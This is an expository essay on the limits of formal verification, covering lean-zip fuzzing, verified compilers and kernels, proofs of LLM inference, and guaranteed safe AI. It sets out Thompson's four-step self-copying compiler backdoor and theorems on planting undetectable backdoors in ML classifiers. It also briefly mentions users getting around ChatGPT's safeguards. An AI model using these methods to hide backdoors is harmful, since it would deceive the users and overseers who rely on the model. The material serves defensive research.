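Many programs use the C library zlib to compress data. By April 2026, ten AI agents working on their own had rewritten it in Lean. The new version, lean-zip, passed the test suite. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents its main theorem, which is that compressing and then decompressing any data shorter than 2^30 bytes (about a gigabyte), at any compression level, gives back exactly the original.

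Two functions that just copied their input would also satisfy this theorem, so other proofs or tests have to show that lean-zip follows the zlib format. The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip compressed itself, but an attacker can send a file that no compressor produced.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of such hostile files in April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, so that the AI agent doing the testing, Claude, would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then used *fuzzers*, programs that run software on huge numbers of altered inputs and record any that make it misbehave. Sixteen fuzzers ran lean-zip about 105 million times in 19 hours, with tools that detect invalid uses of memory. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses in zlib.

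Claude found no memory faults in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime system, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To read n bytes from a file, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers wraps around at 2^64, so if n was 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. It then copied the file into that space and overwrote the memory beyond it. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header could trigger the overflow. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

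The other bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP headers, and the agents had proved nothing about that code. The header of a 156-byte file could give the size of its contents as several exabytes, and lean-zip would try to allocate that much memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by first comparing the size in the header with the size of the file. If the agents had been required to prove that lean-zip never tries to allocate more bytes than the file contains, they would have had to fix this bug, and the false header could not have reached the bug in the runtime.

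The absence of memory faults is impressive, but the round-trip theorem probably explains little of it. Lean's design prevents most memory faults in any program written in it, even if no one has proved a theorem about the program.

The nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September 2026 relied on another kind of runtime bug. Some Lean functions have both a logical definition, which proofs use, and separate compiled code, which runs. The proof exploited a function that cuts text. Given an extremely large position, its definition returned an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole original. Trail of Bits turned this mismatch into a contradiction by writing a proof that ran the compiled code, and an axiom audit would have revealed that the proof did so. But a program honestly proved correct from the definition could also have given a wrong answer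 when it ran. Rechecking that proof with other kernels would not have caught the error, because the proof would have been valid.

### Where testers found faults in other verified software

Two older studies looked for faults in verified software on a larger scale. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program has only one correct result under the rules of C, so if two compilers produce code that prints different results, at least one compiler is wrong. The team reported more than 325 bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

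They also tested CompCert, Leroy's verified compiler. One of their test programs checked whether −1 is at most "1 and x", which is either 0 or 1. The result should be true, but the code CompCert produced returned false because it compared the numbers as if they could not be negative, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which nobody had verified at the time.

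Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field for that number cannot hold anything below −32,768. The model omitted this limit, so the proof could not rule the instruction out. The assembler, which turns such instructions into machine code, rejected the instruction.

Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking for bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, and found none. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in the equivalent stages. They did find bugs elsewhere in CompCert, and its main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end.

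Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data, following a protocol proved correct. In more than eight months of reading and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

Eleven of the bugs were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the protocol to the network and the disk. Chapar's protocol assumes a reliable network, but its shim layer sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. Suppose one user stores "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply". If the network delivers the "NA" message again, a third user can read "Reply" and then find "NA" where the request should be, an error the protocol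 is meant to prevent.

Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools accept an incorrect program. The remaining two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification, for instance, did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request only once.

The table shows where the faults lay in all three investigations, leaving out a handful of cases in which CompCert crashed while compiling.

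| Software tested | Unverified code around the verified part | Specification or formal model | Runtime or verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CompCert | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 11 | 2 | 3 |

None of the 26 faults came from verified code violating its specification. The CompCert result is the strongest evidence that verification works, because the same tests found wrong code in every other compiler. The counts are weaker evidence of where the remaining faults are, because they depend on where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware. Their results do suggest that testing is useful for the shim layers, specifications and auxiliary tools. These parts came to only a few hundred lines, and a toolkit that tests just them detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

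### A back door that appears in no source code

The proofs about lean-zip, and most of those about the distributed systems, concern source code, but a processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reading the source code of every program, including the compiler, is not enough to rule out a back door.

Thompson starts with a harmless example. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab character, whose code is 11. The C compiler is itself written in C, and someone who adds `\v` to the language must first put the number 11 in the compiler's source. After compiling and installing this version, the programmer can replace the 11 with `\v`, because the installed compiler already translates `\v` to 11. Every later compiler gets the number from the compiler that built it, even though 11 no longer appears in the source.

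An attacker can pass on a back door in the same way:

1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the source of the login program and makes it accept a secret password.
2. Add code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both of these additions.
3. Compile this source and install the resulting compiler.
4. Delete both additions from the source.

From then on, the installed compiler adds the secret password whenever it compiles the login program. If it is used to recompile the compiler from clean source, the new compiler has the back door too. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

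An attacker could use the same method against a proof checker. The compiler would detect the checker's source and add a rule that accepts any proof containing a certain pattern. A soundness proof about the checker's source would still be valid, but it would not apply to the program that runs.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for such back doors from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It needs a second compiler, preferably one with no shared history. In the simplest case, the compiler under test was built from its own source by an earlier copy of itself, and the test has four steps:

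1. Compile the source with the compiler under test, and confirm that the result is identical to that compiler. A corrupted compiler can pass this step, but a failure shows that the tester has not reproduced the original conditions.
2. Compile the same source with the second compiler. Call the result stage 1.
3. Compile the same source again, this time with stage 1. Call the result stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with the compiler under test, bit by bit.

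Stage 1 and the compiler under test will contain different machine code, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But if both are faithful translations of the source, they behave alike, just as two compilers may turn a program that prints the result of 2 + 2 into very different files that both print 4. A compiler's output is another program, so stage 1 and a faithful compiler under test must produce identical files when they compile the same source. Stage 2 is then identical to the compiler under test.

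If the compiler under test has Thompson's back door and the second compiler does not, the final comparison shows a difference. The source is clean, so neither stage 1 nor stage 2 has the back door.

Wheeler stated the assumptions in formal logic and used an automatic prover to show that a match implies that the source and the compiler correspond. The most important assumptions are these:

- The second compiler, the machine and the comparison tool contain nothing that corrupts this particular compilation. They may have other bugs or even other back doors.
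- The second compiler handles every language feature that the source uses, in the way that the source requires.
- The compiler under test always produces the same output from the same input, so it must not insert the current time, for example.

Wheeler tested the method on GCC, the most widely used free C compiler, with Intel's compiler as the second one. The files did not match at first, and he searched for a long time before he found the cause. According to GCC's instructions, the build process recompiled everything, but it reused one library from an earlier stage. The files matched exactly after he corrected this. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but it may have an innocent explanation.

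Wheeler gives two reasons not to use a trustworthy second compiler for everything. It may be slow, produce slow programs or lack features that other programs need. Relying on it alone would also let an attacker succeed by corrupting that one compiler, whereas with double compilation the attacker has to corrupt both in the same way. The tester can make this harder by choosing the second compiler at the last moment, keeping it secret, or repeating the test with several.

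Two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same self-copying back door by accident. Even ordinary compiler bugs seem to coincide rarely, since Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result on a Csmith program. Separately written programs often failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but those programs had to agree on a million different inputs, whereas here only one input matters, the source of the compiler.

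The test shows only that the compiler matches its source. Someone still has to read every version of the source for malicious code. An attacker could put the self-copying code into version 2 of the source and remove it from version 3. If version 2 built version 3, the back door would survive, and a reader who looked only at versions 1 and 3 would find nothing. Wheeler therefore recommends testing each release before using it to compile anything.

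### Starting from 357 bytes

Another defence is to build a compiler without relying on an existing one. *Bootstrapping* does this in stages, starting from a program small enough for a person to check by hand. The Guix project announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) that its system for building and installing free software could build more than 22,000 packages starting from a 357-byte program.

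This program, hex0, converts pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes and ignores comments. In its own source, for example, the digits 58 stand for one processor instruction, and a comment beside them explains what the instruction does. A reader can check the 357 bytes against the source one by one, so nobody needs a compiler to translate the source into bytes.

Hex0 builds a slightly more convenient version of itself, and several more such steps produce a compiler for a simple form of C. That compiler builds Mes, which includes a fuller C compiler used to build TinyCC, a small compiler. Later steps produce a version of GCC from the early 2000s and then newer versions. Each step uses only source code and the programs that earlier steps produced. A compiler built this way could also serve as the second compiler in Wheeler's test.

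When Guix made the announcement, the process still depended on a ready-made 25-megabyte program, about 73,000 times as large as hex0, to run the first steps. Those steps also ran on an existing Linux kernel, which could in principle have altered the results. Bootstrapping removes compilers of unknown origin, but someone still has to read the source code at every stage.

### Proofs that reach the machine code

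Wheeler's test and bootstrapping connect machine code to source code, but neither shows that the compiler translates programs correctly. A verified compiler can provide both guarantees if its proof covers the compiler's own machine code.

CakeML is a programming language related to Milner's ML, and its compiler is verified in the proof assistant HOL4. In *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend*, Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019) explain how they compiled the compiler without relying on an existing one. They defined it as a function in HOL4's logic and proved that its output always behaves as its input does. They then had HOL4 calculate, by logical steps, the result of this function applied to the compiler's own source. This calculation yields a theorem that the function produces a particular piece of machine code. Together, the two theorems show that this machine code is a correct compiler.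 A corrupted compiler therefore cannot insert a back door unless it has already corrupted HOL4.

The machine code that CakeML produces includes its own runtime system, and the proof covers that too. The runtime includes the garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, and the library for arithmetic on large numbers. Lean's runtime has no such proof, which is why Breitner also made con-ron, the Rust version of con-leche.

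*A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) describes Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light built on CakeML. Because HOL Light follows Milner's design, a bug in the compiler of its programming language could let other code forge a theorem. Abrahamsson and colleagues proved that no program a user enters into Candle can forge a theorem, then used CakeML to extend the result from source code to machine code. The older proof assistant Milawa also has a soundness proof that reaches machine code.

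Candle's final theorem establishes that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, "exports" means only what Candle sends through one special output channel, which the kernel controls. A user's program can still print "False is a theorem" on the screen as ordinary output, which the theorem does not cover.

A small C file connects the special channel to the outside world, and building Candle requires an ordinary C compiler. A corrupted C compiler could therefore leave the verified machine code unchanged but alter the theorem before it is displayed. Users must also trust HOL4, the operating system and the formal description of the processor.

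### What the seL4 proofs assume about hardware

An operating-system kernel can also be verified. The best-known example is seL4, a *microkernel*, which keeps only the most basic functions of an operating system and leaves the rest to separate programs. Its developers used Isabelle/HOL to prove that its C code meets its specification. For some processors, automatic tools also prove that the machine code matches the C code, so users do not have to trust the C compiler.

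seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. The proofs leave out about 1,200 lines of code that start the system, and about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors. They also assume that this assembly code correctly manages the processor's caches, the small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data.

Other assumptions concern devices such as network cards and disk controllers, which can often write to memory without going through the processor (*direct memory access*). A faulty device, or a faulty driver that gives it the wrong address, could overwrite seL4 itself. The proofs assume that no such device is present or that all of them access only the memory they should, so the drivers for these devices need proofs of their own.

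The proof that secrets do not leak covers the ways one program can pass information to another by changing stored data inside seL4, but it does not cover timing. If an operation takes longer when a secret digit is 1 than when it is 0, another program may be able to work out the digit by timing the operation. seL4's hardware model leaves out some such channels. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion applies only to the channels in the model.

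Every proof about machine code needs a model like this to define what each instruction does. People write the model from the manufacturer's documentation, and the model can be incomplete, as CompCert's description of the PowerPC was. The chip may also differ from the documentation because of a design mistake or tampering. Thompson warned that a well-installed bug in microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside a processor, would be "almost impossible to detect".

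Wheeler concludes that the double-compiling test could work for chips in principle but would be difficult. Files can be checked for an exact match, but two working chips of the same design have small physical differences. Manufacturers often alter a layout during production, and their contracts may prevent even the chip's designers from seeing the changes. Testing one chip would also provide no evidence about the next one from the same factory.

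Even a chip that matches its model perfectly can fail. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and one flipped bit could turn a checker's "reject" into "accept". No proof about software can rule this out, because the proof holds only when the hardware follows its rules. Repeating the check on another machine makes it very unlikely that such an error will go undetected. It does not protect against a design fault that both machines share, which is a reason to run the second check on a different make of processor.

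## Proofs supplied by a model or its owner

In the cases so far, a checker could examine the program, formula, network or theorem that the claim was about. But someone who uses a language model over the internet receives only text. The owner usually keeps the weights secret, and few users could run such a large model themselves. Evidence about the text therefore has to come from the model or its owner, and the user needs a way to check it without trusting either.

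### Interactive proofs

An *interactive proof* is a conversation in which a checker with little computing power questions a powerful, untrusted prover and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Most of the literature calls the checker the verifier. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) states the two requirements. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the checker of a true claim. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, can get a false claim accepted with a probability above some small number s.

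Several proof systems for language models rely on an interactive proof called *sumcheck*. Suppose a prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y add up to 9 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo 97.

1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, and sends the resulting formula, 7x + 1. The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9.
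2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5. The formula gives 36, so the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36.
3. The prover sends a formula for g(5, y), which is 16y + 10. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 10 and 26, add up to 36.
4. The checker picks a random value for y, say 20. The formula gives 330, or 39 modulo 97. The checker works out g(5, 20) directly, gets 39 too, and accepts.

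A prover who claimed that the sum was 10 would have to send a wrong formula in step 1, such as 8x + 1. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most one value of x. Unless the checker picks that value, the prover is left with another false claim and must send another wrong formula in step 3, which step 4 exposes with the same high probability. The false claim therefore survives with probability at most 2/97.

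The checker could have added four terms without help. With 100 variables there would be 2^100 terms, but the conversation would take only 100 rounds. Amit and colleagues note that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. One such question is whether a formula is unsatisfiable, even if the formula has no short written certificate. However, the honest prover may need an impractical amount of time. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes *doubly-efficient* proofs, in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the checker needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

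A record of the conversation doesn't convince anyone else, because the prover could have known the questions in advance. The Fiat–Shamir method produces a certificate that anyone can check by replacing each random question with a *hash*, a scrambled number calculated from everything the prover has sent so far. But a cheating prover can now try many versions in private until it gets questions it can answer, so the guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers call such a scheme an *argument* rather than a proof (*VRMaaS*, 2026).

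### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit and colleagues define a *self-proving model* as one that gives an answer and then tries to prove to a fixed, sound checker that the answer is correct. They tested the idea on computing the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers.

The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and the proof is the pair of integers 1 and −1. The checker confirms that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so none is larger than 53. No pair of integers would make the checker accept a wrong answer. For instance, 1 also divides both numbers, but every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so none equals 1. Because the checker sends no queries and never accepts a wrong answer, the proof is an ordinary certificate.

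They trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| What the model learned from | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards from the checker | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and steps in finding the proofs | 98.6% | 96.0% |

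The model in the first row has the best average, with about two wrong answers in 1,000, but a user cannot tell which ones are wrong. The model in the last row makes about 14 mistakes in 1,000, yet it is safer to use with the checker because the user can rely completely on the 960 answers it proves. The other 40 include all 14 mistakes and about 26 correct answers that the model failed to prove.

The 96% is also an average, and it could fall if users asked about numbers unlike those in training. The model might then prove fewer answers, but it still could not prove a wrong one, because the checker's soundness doesn't depend on the training data.

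Training with rewards from the checker took more than a month on one graphics processor. Amit and colleagues note that developers have since widely adopted the method for full-size language models, under the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. An answer from a model trained this way is guaranteed to be correct only if someone also runs a sound checker on it. An AI system that writes proofs in Lean and uses Lean to check them meets this condition.

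For most requests to a language model, such as those for medical advice or a summary, nobody knows how to write a sound checker. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores training the checker as well as the prover. This could extend the approach to such requests, but a learned checker usually has no proof of soundness.

### Proofs that a particular model gave the answer

The owner of a model can instead prove where an answer came from. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users might want this because a routing service could secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could tamper with the output.

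The owner publishes a *commitment*, a short code calculated from the weights. Finding different weights that match the same code is practically impossible. The owner then sends each response with a proof that the committed weights produce it from the user's prompt. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of that claim, so the weights stay secret.

The proof covers only the calculation. If the committed model outputs 2 + 2 = 5, the owner can give a valid proof that it did. The commitment also does not show that the model is safe or matches its advertised description.

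South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* how an owner can commit to a model's secret weights and prove that the model reached a stated score on a public set of questions. If the owner uses the same commitment for later responses, users can check that those responses come from the model that reached the score. But the owner may have trained the model on those questions, and a high score on a safety test doesn't prove that the model will behave safely on other inputs.

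### Cost and size

Such proofs have recently become possible for much larger models. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues worked with models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that a proof for GPT-2 took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. An earlier system, zkLLM, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. The table compares three systems. The measurement of zkLLM comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the figures for the other two come from Solberg. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

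| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Weights stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 s for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Anthropic's FlashProve system handled a model that uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the proof takes much less computation than one would expect from the model's total parameter count.

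Proving still takes far longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server needs to read the same text. However, Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs only 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving the results of an evaluation with 1,000 responses of this length would cost about $64 and occupy one graphics processor for just over a day.

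Sable's proofs are meant for models whose weights are public. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a model's secret weights.

Full proofs also require a change to the model. Floating-point results depend on the order of operations, and one changed token can change all the text that follows. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's test on Qwen2.5, the two versions ranked the same next token first at 86.3% of positions. On two newer models, the whole-number versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. This loss of accuracy seems tolerable, but the proof applies only to the whole-number version. An owner who keeps serving the original would sometimes be unable to prove an honest response.

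Sable's calculations are modulo a prime of about two billion, so a cheating owner might try to exploit numbers that wrap around. Solberg proved limits on every quantity in the calculation to rule this out.

Proofs also differ in how much of a response they cover. Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof covers only the single most likely next token by default. It doesn't cover random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their responses. A Sable proof covers every token, as well as the sampling and the decision to stop.

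Song proposes leaving the original model unchanged and checking random samples of its calculations, with an allowance for rounding. If half the work is wrong, the probability that 105 samples all miss it is 2^−105. An owner who made 2^64 private attempts would still have only about a 2^−41 probability of success. But under the default settings, an owner could skip or falsify slightly less than half of the work on every response and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would take more than six times as many samples. So far, Song has demonstrated the method mainly on small models.

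### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier with a *backdoor* that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use this example to ask whether the bank could detect the backdoor. They call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

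Their first theorem covers inspectors who can try the classifier on inputs of their choice but cannot look inside it. If *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then every training method has a backdoor that these inspectors cannot detect. Seeing examples of altered inputs doesn't help anyone who lacks the key produce new ones.

The other main theorem is about inspectors who have all the weights and the training data. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, then an undetectable backdoor exists for a training method called *random Fourier features*, whatever the data. The key holder needs to change only about d^ε of the d numbers in an input, where ε can be any fixed number above zero. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, that is about 10 numbers.

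Nobody has proved either assumption, and both would be false if P equalled NP, but much of modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions. The narrow choice of training method is a more important limitation. The random Fourier features method produces a network with one hidden layer, whose weights it picks at random and never adjusts. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for a simple ReLU network, but they leave open whether undetectable backdoors of this stronger kind exist for networks trained in the usual way.

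The theorem also limits certified robustness. In the backdoored network, every input has an adversarial example nearby, so a sound certifier must reject all of the network's outputs. If an efficient certifier accepted outputs of the honestly trained network, it could be used to distinguish the two networks, which the theorem rules out. So no efficient, sound certifier that works from the weights alone can certify networks trained by this method. However, certifiers succeed on networks trained to have small Lipschitz bounds, and a sound certificate rules out any backdoor that works within its radius.

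An inspector might ask for a proof that the company followed the agreed training method. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the computing resources needed for zero-knowledge proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion parameters by adding up measurements of individual operations. But such a proof would miss the tampering in the random Fourier features theorem, where the company follows the agreed method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof would also have to show that those numbers were truly random, or the bank would have to supply them. Neither precaution helps if the bank also relies on the company to choose the method.

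Proofs of inference and evaluation don't protect against backdoors either. A company can commit to a model with a backdoor, and every proof about its outputs and scores will still be valid. A backdoor does much less harm in a self-proving model, because no model can make a sound checker accept a wrong answer. The holder of the backdoor key could only stop the model from proving a correct answer.

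### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to the way people wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

The work starts from an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds and subtracts modulo 97 is wrong on a random 15% of questions. To calculate 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, such as 41. The user asks for 20 + 41, which is 61, and 30 − 41, which is 86, then asks for 61 + 86, which is 50. The probability that all three answers are right is at least 55%. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, an error becomes very unlikely. The method works even if the program always gets 20 + 30 wrong, and the user never learns whether it does.

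An attacker places errors deliberately rather than at random, so Goldwasser and colleagues adapted the method. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and true prices are close to a linear function of a house's features. To price one house, the user picks two random points on a straight line through it and asks the model for the prices there. If the points are 2 and 3 steps away and the prices are 140 and 160, extending the line gives 100 for the house. This calculation doesn't use the model's own price for that house, which a backdoor may have changed. The user repeats the process and takes the median of the results.

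The random points are chosen so that each, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the possible inputs, so an attacker who has corrupted only a few inputs will rarely affect the result. There is a proof that for every input, including one the attacker selects, the prediction is almost certainly within a tolerance δ of the value that a fixed, clean function gives.

This guarantee requires the supplied model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of features and δ is the tolerance. With 50 features and a tolerance of $1,000, the model must be accurate to within $1. Even then, an attacker can move the prediction anywhere within the tolerance. If the noise in the true prices is harmless and random, an improved version of the method reduces the loss of accuracy and prevents attackers from shifting the average prediction.

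Another of their methods produces a complete clean model when the true labels are close to certain simple functions, such as shallow decision trees. It uses the suspect model only to find which input patterns matter, then measures the strength of each pattern from fresh data.

None of these methods needs a security assumption about the supplied model. The model's average accuracy matters, but the user can test that with a small sample. The methods do need to assume something about the world, that the true labels have the required simple form, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can work without some assumption of this kind. When the assumption holds, the user can be confident that the predictions are free of any backdoor, although nobody may ever know whether the model had one. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and the results don't cover language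 models, whose correct outputs don't follow any comparably simple formula.

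## Guaranteed safe AI: safety proofs relative to a model of the world

A proof that a particular model produced a text doesn't show what will happen when somebody acts on that text. An instruction to open a valve may be harmless or disastrous, depending on the pipes behind it. Proving anything about outcomes requires a mathematical description of both the AI system and its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name *guaranteed safe AI* for approaches that work this way. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

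### World model, specification and verifier

The *world model* describes the AI system's surroundings and what could happen in them after each of its outputs. The safety specification defines which of these outcomes are acceptable, or how likely an unacceptable one may be. Dalrymple and colleagues think the public should ideally help set that level of risk. The verifier then produces evidence, such as a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

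The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. When an effect is uncertain, the model should allow too many possibilities rather than too few. If nobody knows how icy a road is, a model of a car might allow any braking distance between 20 and 60 metres. A proof that holds for the whole range also holds for the real road, provided the real braking distance lies within it.

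Developers mostly rely on tests instead. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI today to bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within ten years. A better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### Which levels yield a certificate

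Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10.

| Level | What the verifier does | What a third party can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Runs tests, which may be improvised, standardised or partly random | The results of those tests, by repeating them |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures | Any failure it finds |
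| 6–7 | Samples inputs in a way that would cover all of them if it ran forever | Nothing definite about a run that has stopped |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered | The formula, and the run if they repeat it |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero | The proof, with a small checker |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to follow | The proof, by reading it |

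They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough, although their definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit. Level 9 is the lowest level that produces a certificate outsiders can check without redoing the work. Level 10 adds little for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the checker, which may be a few hundred lines long.

Approaches to world modeling range from level 0, which has no model, to level 5, which needs none because the specification holds in every possible world. At level 1 the model is a black-box simulator learned from data. A proof about such a simulator could be valid, but outsiders could not judge whether the simulator resembles reality. Level 2 uses machine learning to generate causal models, which people can test against scientific theories. At level 3, human experts have read and audited the whole model. At level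 4 there is also a proof that the model follows from the laws of physics.

Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. Level 1 is a panel of human judges, and level 2 consists of instructions in ordinary language that an AI system interprets, so neither gives a checker a formal statement. Level 3 consists of hand-written rules for limited properties. At level 4, the rules are written in logic but use neural networks to recognise things like an injured person. A checker could accept a proof about such rules even though nobody knows exactly what the networks recognise. Level 5 allows AI to write the rules if people audit every part. Level 6 consists of hand-written rules for broad properties, and level 7 would capture everything people might want in every situation.

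To check a certificate and understand what it guarantees, a stranger therefore needs a verifier at level 9 or above, a world model at level 3 or above, and a specification at level 3, 5 or 6.

### From a world model to a certificate

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, the largest programme based on these ideas. In *Funded projects*, ARIA describes the certificates it wants as "efficiently checkable arguments" that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. One project studies *supermartingales*, which can serve as certificates when chance plays a part. A supermartingale gives every situation a risk score that, on average, never rises.

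As a simplified example, suppose a small neural network steers a drone that starts 20 metres from a power line. In the world model, each second the network steers away from the line, the drone moves one metre further from it with probability 2/3, and otherwise a gust pushes it one metre closer. The specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that the drone ever touches the line.

The certificate is a formula for the risk score: at a distance of d metres, the score is 1/2^d. The checker has to confirm four things:

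- The score is never negative, and it is 1 at the power line.
- The network steers away from the line at every distance.
- The average score after the next second is never higher than the current score. One metre further away halves the score and one metre closer doubles it, so the average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1 times the current score.
- The score at the start is below one in a million. At 20 metres it is 1/1,048,576.

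Because the average score never rises, it stays at or below 1/1,048,576 however long the drone flies. Every collision contributes a score of 1 to that average. The probability of a collision is therefore also at most 1/1,048,576, because a higher probability would push the average above that limit.

The position and speed of a real drone vary continuously, and nobody could write the score by hand. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 statement of the programme's aims, proposes training another neural network to compute it. The checker must then test the conditions for every possible state, so the limits on verifying neural networks apply here too.

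### A one-in-a-million proof with a 1% doubt

Suppose gusts actually push the drone closer with probability 0.4 rather than 1/3. The certificate is still a valid proof about the model, but the true probability of a collision is (0.4/0.6)^20, or about 0.0003, which is 300 times the permitted risk. If gusts pushed the drone closer with probability one half, it would be certain to hit the line eventually.

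Modellers can allow for such errors if they foresee them. If the model covers every gust probability up to 0.4, the score (2/3)^d works as a certificate, but the drone then has to start 35 metres from the line instead of 20 to stay within the limit. Modellers can't make the same allowance for a hazard they didn't think of, such as a second drone.

In general, let m be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters, and h the probability of harm if it is right. In the worst case, harm is certain whenever the model is wrong, so the best overall limit is

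P(harm) ≤ m + (1 − m) × h

| Proved limit if the model is right | Chance that the model is wrong | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.0101% |

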